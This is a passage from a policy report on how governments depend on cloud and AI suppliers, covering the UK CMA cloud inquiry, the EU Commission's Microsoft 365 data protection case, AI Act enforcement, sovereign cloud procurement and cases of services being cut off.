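The group found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Customers who considered moving faced egress fees, technical differences between the clouds and staff who knew only one system, and many decided that moving was not worthwhile. Low switching could also mean that customers are content, and many told the CMA that they valued the quality and innovation they received. But Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, which strong competition would normally reduce. The group calculated that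 if prices were 5% above a competitive level, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. Based on the government's estimate of its own spending, the public sector's share would be roughly £50 million.

The group rejected the complaint that committed-spend discounts harm competition. It found that they influence where customers place their work, but that rivals can match them at a profit. It reached a similar view on free cloud credits but warned that this could change if the credits grew. It also found that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, but expected AI to matter more as customers bought models and other services from the same supplier.

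The group's harshest findings concerned Microsoft's software licences. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google to run products such as Windows Server and SQL Server on their clouds, and for some products this wholesale price is higher than the retail price some of Microsoft's own cloud customers pay. Suppose AWS and Azure both charge £100 a month for a machine, and the database licence costs £50 on Azure, but Microsoft charges AWS £70 for it. A department would pay £150 on Azure and £170 on AWS. To match Azure, Amazon would have to cut the price of its machine by a fifth, however efficient its data centres were.

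The group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services. Parliament created this status in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It lets the CMA set rules for a company's conduct and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. The group described this as the only remedy that could address all the problems it had found.

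### What Amazon and Microsoft promised

In March 2026 the board decided not to open designation investigations into either company's cloud business. It accepted changes that the two companies had worked out with CMA staff, and promised to review them after six months (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026).

| Subject | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data out when switching | Free for 180 days, up from 60 | Free for 180 days, up from 90 |
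| Moving data between clouds in daily use | At cost, now including its premium network | At cost, with some free transfers over direct links |
| Direct links between data centres | To AWS by summer 2026, to Google by early 2027 | To Google first, to Microsoft by summer 2026 |
| Legal form | Changes to British contracts | An addendum that applies automatically |
| Licences for Microsoft software on rival clouds | No material progress | Does not apply |

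Free transfers now also cover a customer that moves a single service and keeps the rest. Critics complained that the promises were not binding, and Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, told The Stack (*AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*) that such commitments are hard to enforce. This is only partly right for egress fees, because both companies agreed to put the new terms into customers' contracts, so a customer can sue over them. But the CMA cannot fine either company for breaking its promises.

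The larger weakness is that the promises probably cost the companies little. The EU's Data Act already required them to limit data transfer charges from September 2025 and forbids all switching charges from January 2027, so much of the offer gave British customers what the companies had to give EU customers anyway. Transfer charges are also one of the smaller costs of leaving a provider. Rewriting software costs more, and the promises on shared technical standards and better documentation reduce that cost only slightly.

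The CMA reached a similar view at its six-month review, concluding that the companies had taken steps to deliver the changes but could do more (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on the systems that control who may log in and what they may do, and on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs in much the same way on different clouds. Both affect how easily programs move between clouds. The inquiry group had found in 2025 that technical barriers discourage switching, and the CMA is now considering where it could make moving easier.

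### The separate inquiry into Microsoft's software

Microsoft had offered nothing substantial on licences, so the CMA used its formal powers. It opened an investigation on 14 May 2026 and on 16 October proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The proposal covers PC operating systems, office software, security software, server operating systems and databases, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use, according to Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*. Designation would not itself impose any rules or mean that Microsoft had broken the law, and the CMA would have to consult separately on each rule.

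The inquiry covers AI because Microsoft has built Copilot into office programs that most employers already use. The CMA will examine whether customers can freely choose other AI tools and whether rivals can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Microsoft replied that "all our products including Copilot are open and interoperable", as quoted in The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026). The government buys Copilot under the same agreement as its office software and cloud services, so it is a customer for the kind of package the CMA is investigating.

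The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December. Microsoft argued that the scope was too broad and that commercial success did not prove entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Google supported designation, as did the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group that includes Google. The coalition cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the public sector about £60 million a year. Google would gain from the remedy, so its support is weak evidence of the merits, but the CMA's inquiry group had independently reached the same view of the licences. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027.

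### Why the CMA accepted promises

The CMA said it accepted the companies' promises because this was faster. The companies could change their contracts at once, whereas a designation investigation takes up to nine months and rules come only after that. The board also had limited staff, and it judged Microsoft's software more urgent because AI was changing it quickly. It kept the option of formal action if the promises failed. Meek, who had led the group that recommended designation, told The Stack that the decision was "a perfectly sensible and pragmatic approach".

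This explanation fits the pattern of the decisions, since the CMA acted informally where the companies made promises and formally where Microsoft did not. It explains the timing less well. The board took eight months to decide after the inquiry ended, nearly as long as a designation investigation would have lasted. Both companies could have made the same promises during such an investigation, and would have had more reason to make them generous.

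The government's growth policy also played a part in the decision. In 2025 ministers gave the CMA a "strategic steer" to use its digital powers flexibly and proportionately in support of growth, and the board listed this among the factors it considered. The policy affected other cases too. The CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google over their app stores, as Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* points out. But it had already designated those two companies in October 2025, so it can move directly to binding rules if they break their commitments, whereas it would first have to investigate Amazon.

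In January 2025 ministers forced out the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because they thought the regulator was doing too little for growth. They appointed Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business from 2016 to 2020, as interim chair. Gurr had no vote on the cloud inquiry's findings, which the independent group decided. He recused himself from the board's decision in March 2026, and Justin Basini, the senior independent director, chaired the discussion.

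Recusal keeps a chair out of decisions about a former employer, but it cannot remove his influence over the regulator's general priorities, such as how readily it should accept promises. Amazon benefited from the decision, since only Microsoft now faces a designation investigation. But Amazon has no equivalent of Microsoft's software licences, which gave the CMA a reason unrelated to Gurr to treat the two companies differently. No published evidence shows that he influenced the outcome.

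The effect of American trade pressure is harder to assess. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or rules burdened American companies, and named Britain among those whose digital taxes they should examine. That September Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement alongside large investment pledges, including £22 billion from Microsoft. In December the press reported that Washington had suspended the agreement, partly over Britain's digital services tax. Trade pressure may have softened the CMA's treatment of the cloud businesses, but it did not stop the CMA from acting against American companies. The CMA designated Apple and Google a few weeks after the agreement, and opened the Microsoft investigation while trade relations were still difficult.

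Dependence is the least supported explanation. If officials had feared retaliation, they should have been most careful with Microsoft, whose software runs on most government desktops, but the CMA has pursued Microsoft furthest. Neither company is known to have threatened to reduce its service to the government, and doing so would have damaged its business with its other large customers. The government also has a reason to want stronger remedies, because lower prices would save it money.

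Dependence may have had a less visible effect. Smaller cloud companies told the CMA that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. A government that has built its plans for AI and public services around these companies may also come to see their investment as part of its own growth policy. If so, the steer to the CMA would partly reflect dependence. The published documents are not enough to establish this, because ministers would probably have pursued growth and foreign investment even if departments had run their own servers.

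The CMA also declined to decide how much Britain should rely on foreign suppliers, saying that questions of sovereignty were for ministers. It offered to advise departments on using their purchases to strengthen competition. A department can ask for portable software or free data transfers in its next contract without a designation, so the government, as a customer, could seek some of what the CMA wants.

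### Structural separation

American reformers want a stricter remedy called structural separation, in which a law bars a company that runs essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that depend on it. The United States applied the idea to railways in 1906, when a law stopped them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so that they could not favour their own coal over a rival's. Ramzanali would apply it to the cloud, which would force Amazon, Microsoft and Google to separate their clouds from their AI models and other businesses.

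His argument rests on conflicts of interest. A cloud company that owns an AI developer, or a large share of one, also sells computing power to that developer's competitors. It can give scarce chips to its own developer, or make a rival's model harder to use on its platform. In *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, he writes that the FTC found hyperscalers putting large companies they had invested in ahead of smaller start-ups when chips were short. A regulator could forbid such favouritism but would then have to check the company's internal decisions about hundreds of products, whereas separating the cloud business from the AI developer would remove the motive.

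He pairs separation with neutrality and portability rules. The neutrality rules would require a cloud company to serve all customers on equal terms and stop bundling cloud with other products, as Baratta explains in The American Prospect. The portability rules would make it easier to move data and programs. His plan also includes security measures, such as identity checks on customers and restrictions on ownership by foreign adversaries.

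One objection to separation is that it could slow investment. The hyperscalers pay for data centres and AI research partly from the profits of their other businesses, and a standalone cloud company might build less or charge more. The CMA's group accepted that this investment can benefit customers, but also saw that it could deter new competitors. Suppliers also argue that their size gives customers better security and lower costs, as The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026) reports. Customers may also value buying a model, a database and storage that already work together. And since the CMA found in 2025 that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, opponents can say that a break-up would address a harm that has barely appeared. Supporters would answer that a break-up would be harder to carry out after the harm had appeared.

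Separation would also do little to help a department leave Azure, because software written for Azure would still need rewriting if Azure became an independent company. Portability rules would help more with that. Separation would help more with licensing, because a software company that no longer owned a cloud would have no reason to charge Amazon more than Azure, though it could still overcharge everyone equally. The new companies would still be American, so the data they hold would remain subject to the CLOUD Act.

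The effect on AI oversight would be mixed. A government investigating Gemini would have less to fear from a dispute, because the company under investigation would no longer host its files. But the government would also lose some leverage, since taking its cloud business away from Google would no longer hurt Gemini's owner.

Britain has legal powers to break up companies after a market investigation. The CMA's predecessor used them to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. The cloud group preferred rules that the CMA could adjust as the market changed. A British order to split three American companies would also have been hard to carry out without American support. In the United States, bills from both parties to separate digital businesses have not gained enough support to pass.

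### Voluntary agreements with AI developers

Britain relies on voluntary agreements for AI models too. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would legislate to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Britain still had no such law. Existing laws on data protection, competition and product safety apply to AI, but none requires a developer to let the government test a new model before release.

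Ministers signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None is legally binding. Each combines cooperation on safety with plans to use the company's products or research. Anthropic agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services, and the government later chose the company to help build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK. OpenAI agreed to look at uses of AI in areas such as justice and education, and at investing in British data centres. Google DeepMind offered British scientists early access to some of its research tools.

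The safety part depends on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Developers give it access voluntarily, sometimes before release. This has advantages over a law because the institute can change its tests as models change, and developers may share more with researchers they trust than with an inspector who could fine them. But a developer can refuse access or release a model before the tests are finished, and the institute cannot stop it.

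Dependence on the developers cannot explain why the promised law stalled, because it had already slipped by early 2025, when departments were mostly still trying out AI products. Press reports at the time said that ministers were holding back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, which opposed strict regulation of AI. Dependence could matter more from now on, as services such as the GOV.UK assistant come to rely on particular models. Even without a new law, the government could make access for the institute a condition of buying a model. The memoranda cover both testing and public-sector use, but do not make one a condition of the other.

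## The European Commission as Microsoft's customer and supervisor of its AI models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, both buys cloud services and regulates the companies that sell them, whereas in Britain the departments that buy these services are separate from the regulator that investigates the sellers. The Commission runs its offices on Microsoft 365, the subscription package that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The officials who buy software work in a different department from the AI Office, but both departments answer to the same commissioners.

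In one well-documented case, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) challenged the Commission's use of Microsoft's products on data protection grounds. The EDPS is an independent authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

### A licence without a competition

The Commission negotiates a single Microsoft licence agreement for itself and other EU bodies. In 2021 it awarded the agreement without inviting other bids, because only Microsoft can license Microsoft's software. In its public notice of the award, *DIGIT/A3/PN/2021/001 Microsoft Licenses* (2021), the Commission added that the continuity of its computer systems required "continued contracting with Microsoft". It was in effect citing lock-in as a legal reason not to hold a competition. *Windows dressing*, by OpenForum Europe, a group that campaigns for open-source software, traces such negotiated agreements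 back more than 20 years.

The notice gives the contract's value as €1 because EU bodies buy the licences through a reseller under another contract. According to the ECB's *Use of inter-institutional framework agreements*, the European Central Bank spent €5.7 million on Microsoft licences and maintenance in 2025. If all the EU institutions together spent twenty times as much, the total would be about €114 million, less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue of more than $280 billion. Even a credible threat by the Commission to leave would therefore put little pressure on Microsoft. The Commission has far more influence over the company as a regulator.

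### What the data protection supervisor found

The EDPS had already investigated the previous agreement, signed in 2018. The EDPS (2020) reported that the agreement let Microsoft define and change how it processed the institutions' data. According to Tech Monitor, the EDPS also called the institutions' contractual remedies "meaningless in practice". More than 45,000 staff, including the EDPS's own, used Microsoft's products at the time. The EDPS made 37 recommendations, including that the institutions renegotiate the agreement.

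The 2021 agreement gave the institutions better audit rights and set out Microsoft's duties more clearly. Five days after the Commission signed it, the EDPS opened a second investigation because several of its main concerns remained. It issued its decision on 8 March 2024 and found three kinds of infringement:

- **Purposes.** The contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why. The data included records that could reveal a user's activities in extreme detail.
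- **Transfers abroad.** The Commission had not worked out which data went to which recipients in which countries, so it could not tell what protection the data needed.
- **Disclosure.** Foreign law could prevent Microsoft from telling the Commission that an authority had demanded its data. The Commission had also not assessed the laws of all the countries to which data might go.

In *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the EDPS announced a reprimand of the Commission and two orders. From 9 December 2024, the Commission had to stop all data flows from Microsoft 365 to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors in countries outside the European Economic Area that had no "adequacy decision", a formal finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. By the same date, it had to make the rest of its use of Microsoft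 365 comply with the law.

The first order did not stop transfers to the United States, because the Commission had adopted an adequacy decision for certified American companies in July 2023. The Commission had thus used one of its own regulatory powers to exclude the most disputed destination from the order.

### How much the Commission's dependence affected the order

The Commission gained some time because it depended on Microsoft. It argued that a suspension would be disproportionate, and the EDPS (2024) delayed the order by nine months so that the Commission could keep working. The EDPS also noted that the infringements might justify wider limits on the use of Microsoft 365, but considered such limits disproportionate at that stage.

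However, the EDPS did not accept that the Commission needed the cloud version. It pointed out that many EU bodies, including the EDPS itself, worked without it, and that the Commission could run Microsoft's software on its own servers. It also rejected two milder remedies. The Commission had proposed an audit of Microsoft, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary had proposed that the EDPS invite the Commission to renegotiate. The EDPS answered that an audit establishes facts but does not enforce the law, that it had no legal power merely to "invite" compliance, and that a recommendation alone would not be effective enough. It also held against the Commission the lack of significant progress on several of the most serious concerns from 2020.

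In May 2024 the Commission asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Microsoft brought its own case four days later. heise's *Microsoft 365* (2024) reports that the Commission made 13 legal arguments and Microsoft four, and that both called the remedies disproportionate. The Commission and Microsoft were thus both defending their contract against a regulator that wanted better terms for the Commission. Dependence on Microsoft could explain this, but institutions also have ordinary reasons to contest a reprimand and a reading of the law they disagree with. Both cases were still pending in December 2024, when the Commission sent the EDPS its report on how it had complied.

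### Whether the regulator changed Microsoft's terms

Talks continued for another seven months. On 3 July 2025 the Commission submitted further changes to the contract, and eight days later the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, closed the case. The closing letter, Wiewiórowski (2025), *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, lets readers compare what the regulator ordered with what it accepted.

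| Subject | Order of March 2024 | Position accepted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Specify which data Microsoft may process and why | The contract specifies both, with safeguards if Microsoft changes its services |
| Transfers to countries without an adequacy decision | Suspend all of them | Occasional transfers to countries listed in the contract, under a public-interest exception |
| Telling the Commission about demands for data held in Europe | Only EU or national law may prevent it | Included in the contract |
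| Handing over data held in Europe | Only when EU or national law requires it | Included in the contract |

The regulator changed the terms on purposes and disclosure but accepted less than it had ordered on transfers. The practical difference may be small, because the Commission and Microsoft provided records showing that such transfers had been rare since December 2024. Some of the other measures were still only planned when the case closed.

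The comparison with 2020 is the best evidence that the order made the difference. The customer, the supplier and the degree of dependence were much the same, but recommendations in 2020 left the main problems in place, while a binding order with a deadline led to a revised contract within 16 months. The order was not the only cause. Microsoft had promised in 2021 to keep European customers' data in Europe, and completing that project helped reduce transfers. By 2025 it also wanted to reassure European governments worried about relying on American companies.

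The Commission also offered the new terms to the other EU bodies that use the same agreement, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025). One advantage of buying together is that an order against one customer can improve the terms for dozens.

The disclosure terms cannot remove the conflict with American law. If American prosecutors used the CLOUD Act to demand an email stored in Dublin, Microsoft might have to break either the contract or the American order. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* (2025) criticises the EDPS for closing the case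 weeks later. In 2024 the EDPS had found the technical protections against such disclosure ineffective. In his letter, Wiewiórowski relies mainly on new contract terms for this part of the case, which he says add to the existing technical measures. The EDPS also stressed that it had examined only certain provisions and had not confirmed that the Commission complied with data protection law as a whole.

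The case is a limited guide to how the AI Office might treat Microsoft. The EDPS is independent of the Commission and was enforcing the law against Microsoft's customer, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission and would be enforcing the law against Microsoft itself.

### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

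The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $282 billion, so its maximum fine would be roughly $8.5 billion. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

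Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI Office can test models without developers' consent, so it doesn't have to negotiate testing rights through the Commission's software contracts.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the code was finished on 10 July 2025, two months after the Commission's deadline. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

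The AI Office promised that during the code's first year it would help signatories that had not yet met all their commitments, and would not treat them as having broken the code. Its enforcement powers are four months old, and little is public about how it has used them. The Commission would normally begin a case by requesting documents, and it does not have to publish those requests, so the absence of a prominent case this early is not evidence of leniency.

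### Whether dependence has affected AI enforcement

There is no public sign that the Commission treats Microsoft more gently than Meta or xAI, whose products matter much less to its daily work. Such a difference would be expected if its reliance on Microsoft 365 made it cautious. The first-year leniency applied to all signatories, and the duties and fines are the same for every provider.

The Commission's competition cases also count against the idea. In July 2023 it opened an investigation into Microsoft's inclusion of Teams in its office packages (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*). It ended the case in September 2025 without a fine, after Microsoft agreed to sell cheaper versions without Teams. Most of Microsoft's commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee monitors them. The commitments are legally binding,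 unlike the promises that Britain's CMA accepted on cloud services, so the Commission can fine Microsoft for breaking them. In November 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether AWS and Azure should come under its strictest rules for large digital platforms.

The evidence that American trade pressure affects the Commission is clearer. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. According to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner then held up a competition fine against Google. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trade pressure seems to have delayed that decision, and it could also delay an AI case against any large American developer, whether or not the Commission buys from it.

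Industry lobbying is a good explanation for the pressure to weaken the AI Act, and that pressure did not come only from the Commission's American suppliers. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, and some of them had no cloud business to protect. Campaign groups also complained that AI developers had better access than they did to the people drafting the code of practice.

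In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act, mainly by postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission did not propose to postpone its own powers over general-purpose models. It also proposed that the AI Office supervise products whose makers developed the underlying model, which would give the Commission more authority over Google's Gemini products. This suggests that the Commission was not afraid of its suppliers.

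A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than any of these pressures. In 2025 the AI Office had just over 125 employees, who also worked on funding research and promoting the use of AI. Few of them could examine a frontier model, and every large developer employs many more people to answer their questions. The shortage would slow cases against all developers equally.

There is therefore little evidence that dependence has weakened AI supervision, and the other explanations account for what is publicly known. Stronger evidence would be an internal warning from the Commission's software buyers about a planned AI case, or a milder penalty for Microsoft than for another developer that committed the same breach.

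### The Commission's purchase of sovereign cloud services

In October 2025 the Commission invited bids for sovereign cloud services for the EU institutions. In April 2026 it awarded the contract, worth €180 million over six years, to four groups of suppliers. The contract covers infrastructure and platform services, so it does not replace Microsoft 365.

The Commission assessed bidders under its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, whose eight objectives include the supplier's ownership, its exposure to foreign law, control over data and AI, and the origin of its hardware and software. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes two separate measures.

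1. The assurance level runs from SEAL-0, for services entirely under foreign control, to SEAL-4, for services with no critical foreign dependencies. A bidder's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective, so good security cannot make up for poor legal protection. The Commission required at least SEAL-2.
2. The sovereignty score compares the bidders that reach the minimum level. The Commission gives points for each answer and combines the results for the eight objectives into a weighted total.

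According to the framework's weights, as reproduced on the blog dri.es, supply chain counts for 20% of the score and protection from foreign law for 10%. If two bidders have both reached SEAL-2 and differ only in these two categories, a 40-point lead on legal protection adds 4 points to the first bidder's total, while a 25-point lead on supply chain adds 5 points to the second's. The second bidder therefore scores higher overall.

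Critics objected to these weights. PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* (2025) quotes the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand, who called the framework "beyond parody", and warns that an American company could outscore a European one. That is possible on the score alone, but the minimum level removes much of the problem. At SEAL-2, a supplier must at least separate its service legally from the foreign company, so an American hyperscaler selling directly would probably not qualify.

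| Winner | Partners or owner | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | Partners OVHcloud and CleverCloud | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | Owned by Schwarz Group | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway (France) | Owned by Iliad | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | Partners S3NS, Clarence and Mistral | SEAL-2 |

The Proximus group uses S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (European Commission, 2026) explains that the service uses Google's technology but that only EU companies operate it. At SEAL-2, such a service could keep running if Google withdrew, but without updates and security fixes it would become less safe over time, and the institutions would eventually have to move to another service.

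No bidder reached SEAL-4. The Commission concedes that this level is unrealistic for now because Europe relies on foreign chips and other hardware. It has also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set its own four sovereignty levels for public buyers across the EU, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

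The Commission chose four suppliers to avoid being locked in to one, but the contract is small. Spread evenly, €180 million comes to €30 million a year for all the EU institutions. The European Central Bank alone spent €19.7 million in 2025 on cloud services bought through the Commission. The purchase also makes the Commission both a customer of the AI developer Mistral and, through the AI Office, its supervisor. If the Commission comes to rely more on European suppliers, its conflict of interest will involve companies it also wants to see succeed.

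## Three cases of cloud or AI services being cut off

European governments worry about losing an American supplier because American companies have already cut off customers abroad. The prosecutor of an international court lost his Microsoft e-mail account because of US sanctions. Microsoft enforced its own rules against an Israeli intelligence unit. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two AI models. Since each decision had a different source, a precaution that would have protected one of these customers might not have helped another.

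### The International Criminal Court's e-mail

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order allowing sanctions against people who worked on such cases. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target.

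Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president forbid dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order bars Americans and American companies from providing services to anyone on the sanctions list, and people who deliberately violate it can face up to 20 years in prison. The order does not mention e-mail or cloud services, so each supplier had to decide for itself what it could lawfully provide. A cautious company is likely to cut off more services than the law requires, because wrongly dropping one customer would hurt it far less than a prosecution.

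In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. He had also lost access to his bank accounts in Britain.

Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions could be true if the court remained a customer while Khan lost his account. But Microsoft's statement leaves open whether the company closed the account or the court's own administrators did so after talking to it. The difference matters to other customers because, in the second case, an institution gives up one official's account to protect everyone else's service.

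Microsoft's later conduct suggests that the law had left it some choice. In June 2025 the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges under the same executive order. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had not suspended their accounts, and that it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. It may have taken more legal advice, or accepted more legal risk because European governments had begun to question its reliability. In April it had promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe.

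In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German federal government. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported about 1,800 workstations, which is small for a public-sector migration. An American order could not easily stop openDesk, because the court can run it on its own servers or on those of a European company. The change does not help sanctioned officials outside work. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

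If the sanctions were meant to make the court drop its case against Israeli leaders, they had not worked by the end of 2025, when the warrants were still in force. But they made the court's work harder and gave it a reason to leave Microsoft.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, people in the unit described their collection goal as "a million calls an hour".

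On 15 August, in an update to an earlier statement, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, for which it hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. No government ordered Microsoft to act. Its contract gave it the power to do so, because its standard terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

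Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' content, so the reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, showing how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

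An acceptable-use policy is therefore a weak safeguard when the supplier cannot see what the customer is doing. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. It changed its position only after journalists published accounts from people with knowledge of the project. Microsoft's privacy promise also protects the data of hospitals and tax offices, so few governments would want the company to drop it.

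The cut-off came 50 days after the article, which gave the unit time to prepare. The Guardian's reporting, as excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, suggests that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. According to the legal website Lawfare, military officials told Israeli media that the unit had expected the move, backed up the data and suffered no damage. The military had an interest in playing down the loss, though stored recordings would have been easier to move than any analysis tools built on Azure's own AI services.

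Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. The company enforced its rule against one unit and kept the rest of its business with the country. The ICC similarly remained a customer after losing one account.

### Israel's Nimbus contracts with Google and Amazon

Israel had already tried to prevent such a cut-off with other suppliers. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to its ministries and military under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, described leaked Israeli finance ministry documents that set out the contract's terms.

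According to those reports, Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend or restrict the government's use of their clouds, even if they conclude that it breaks their terms of service. Doing so would expose them to financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract. Under such terms, neither company could have done what Microsoft did. If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon under the Nimbus contract, these terms would prevent Amazon from cutting off the unit's access.

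The documents also describe a way for the Israeli government to learn of secret foreign demands for data, such as a CLOUD Act demand with an order not to tell the customer. The company would pay the government a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the country making the demand. Italy's code is 39, so a payment of 3,900 shekels would indicate an Italian demand. If the company could not safely reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels. The European Commission's revised contract with Microsoft is also meant to alert the customer to foreign demands, but it does so openly.

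Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations. Google has said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service, and that the contract is not directed at sensitive military or intelligence work. Google's statements are hard to reconcile with the leaked terms. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the full contract is not public.

Israel negotiated these terms before it had moved to either cloud, while several suppliers were competing for the work. Microsoft was among the losing bidders, and the Guardian's sources said refusing some of Israel's conditions hurt its bid. The case supports the advice that a government should settle its terms before it depends on a supplier. But Israel used its strong position to stop its suppliers from limiting how it used the technology. A health ministry might want the same clause for an ordinary reason, such as keeping its hospitals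 running during a billing dispute.

A no-suspension clause binds only the supplier. If the US government ordered Amazon to stop serving an Israeli agency, Amazon would have to break either the contract or American law. Breaking the contract and paying the penalty would be safer.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used this kind of power on AI models for the first time. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same underlying Claude model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

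| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raises concerns about Fable 5 with senior US officials |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
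| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has access to Mythos 5 |

The order covered every foreign national, abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards.

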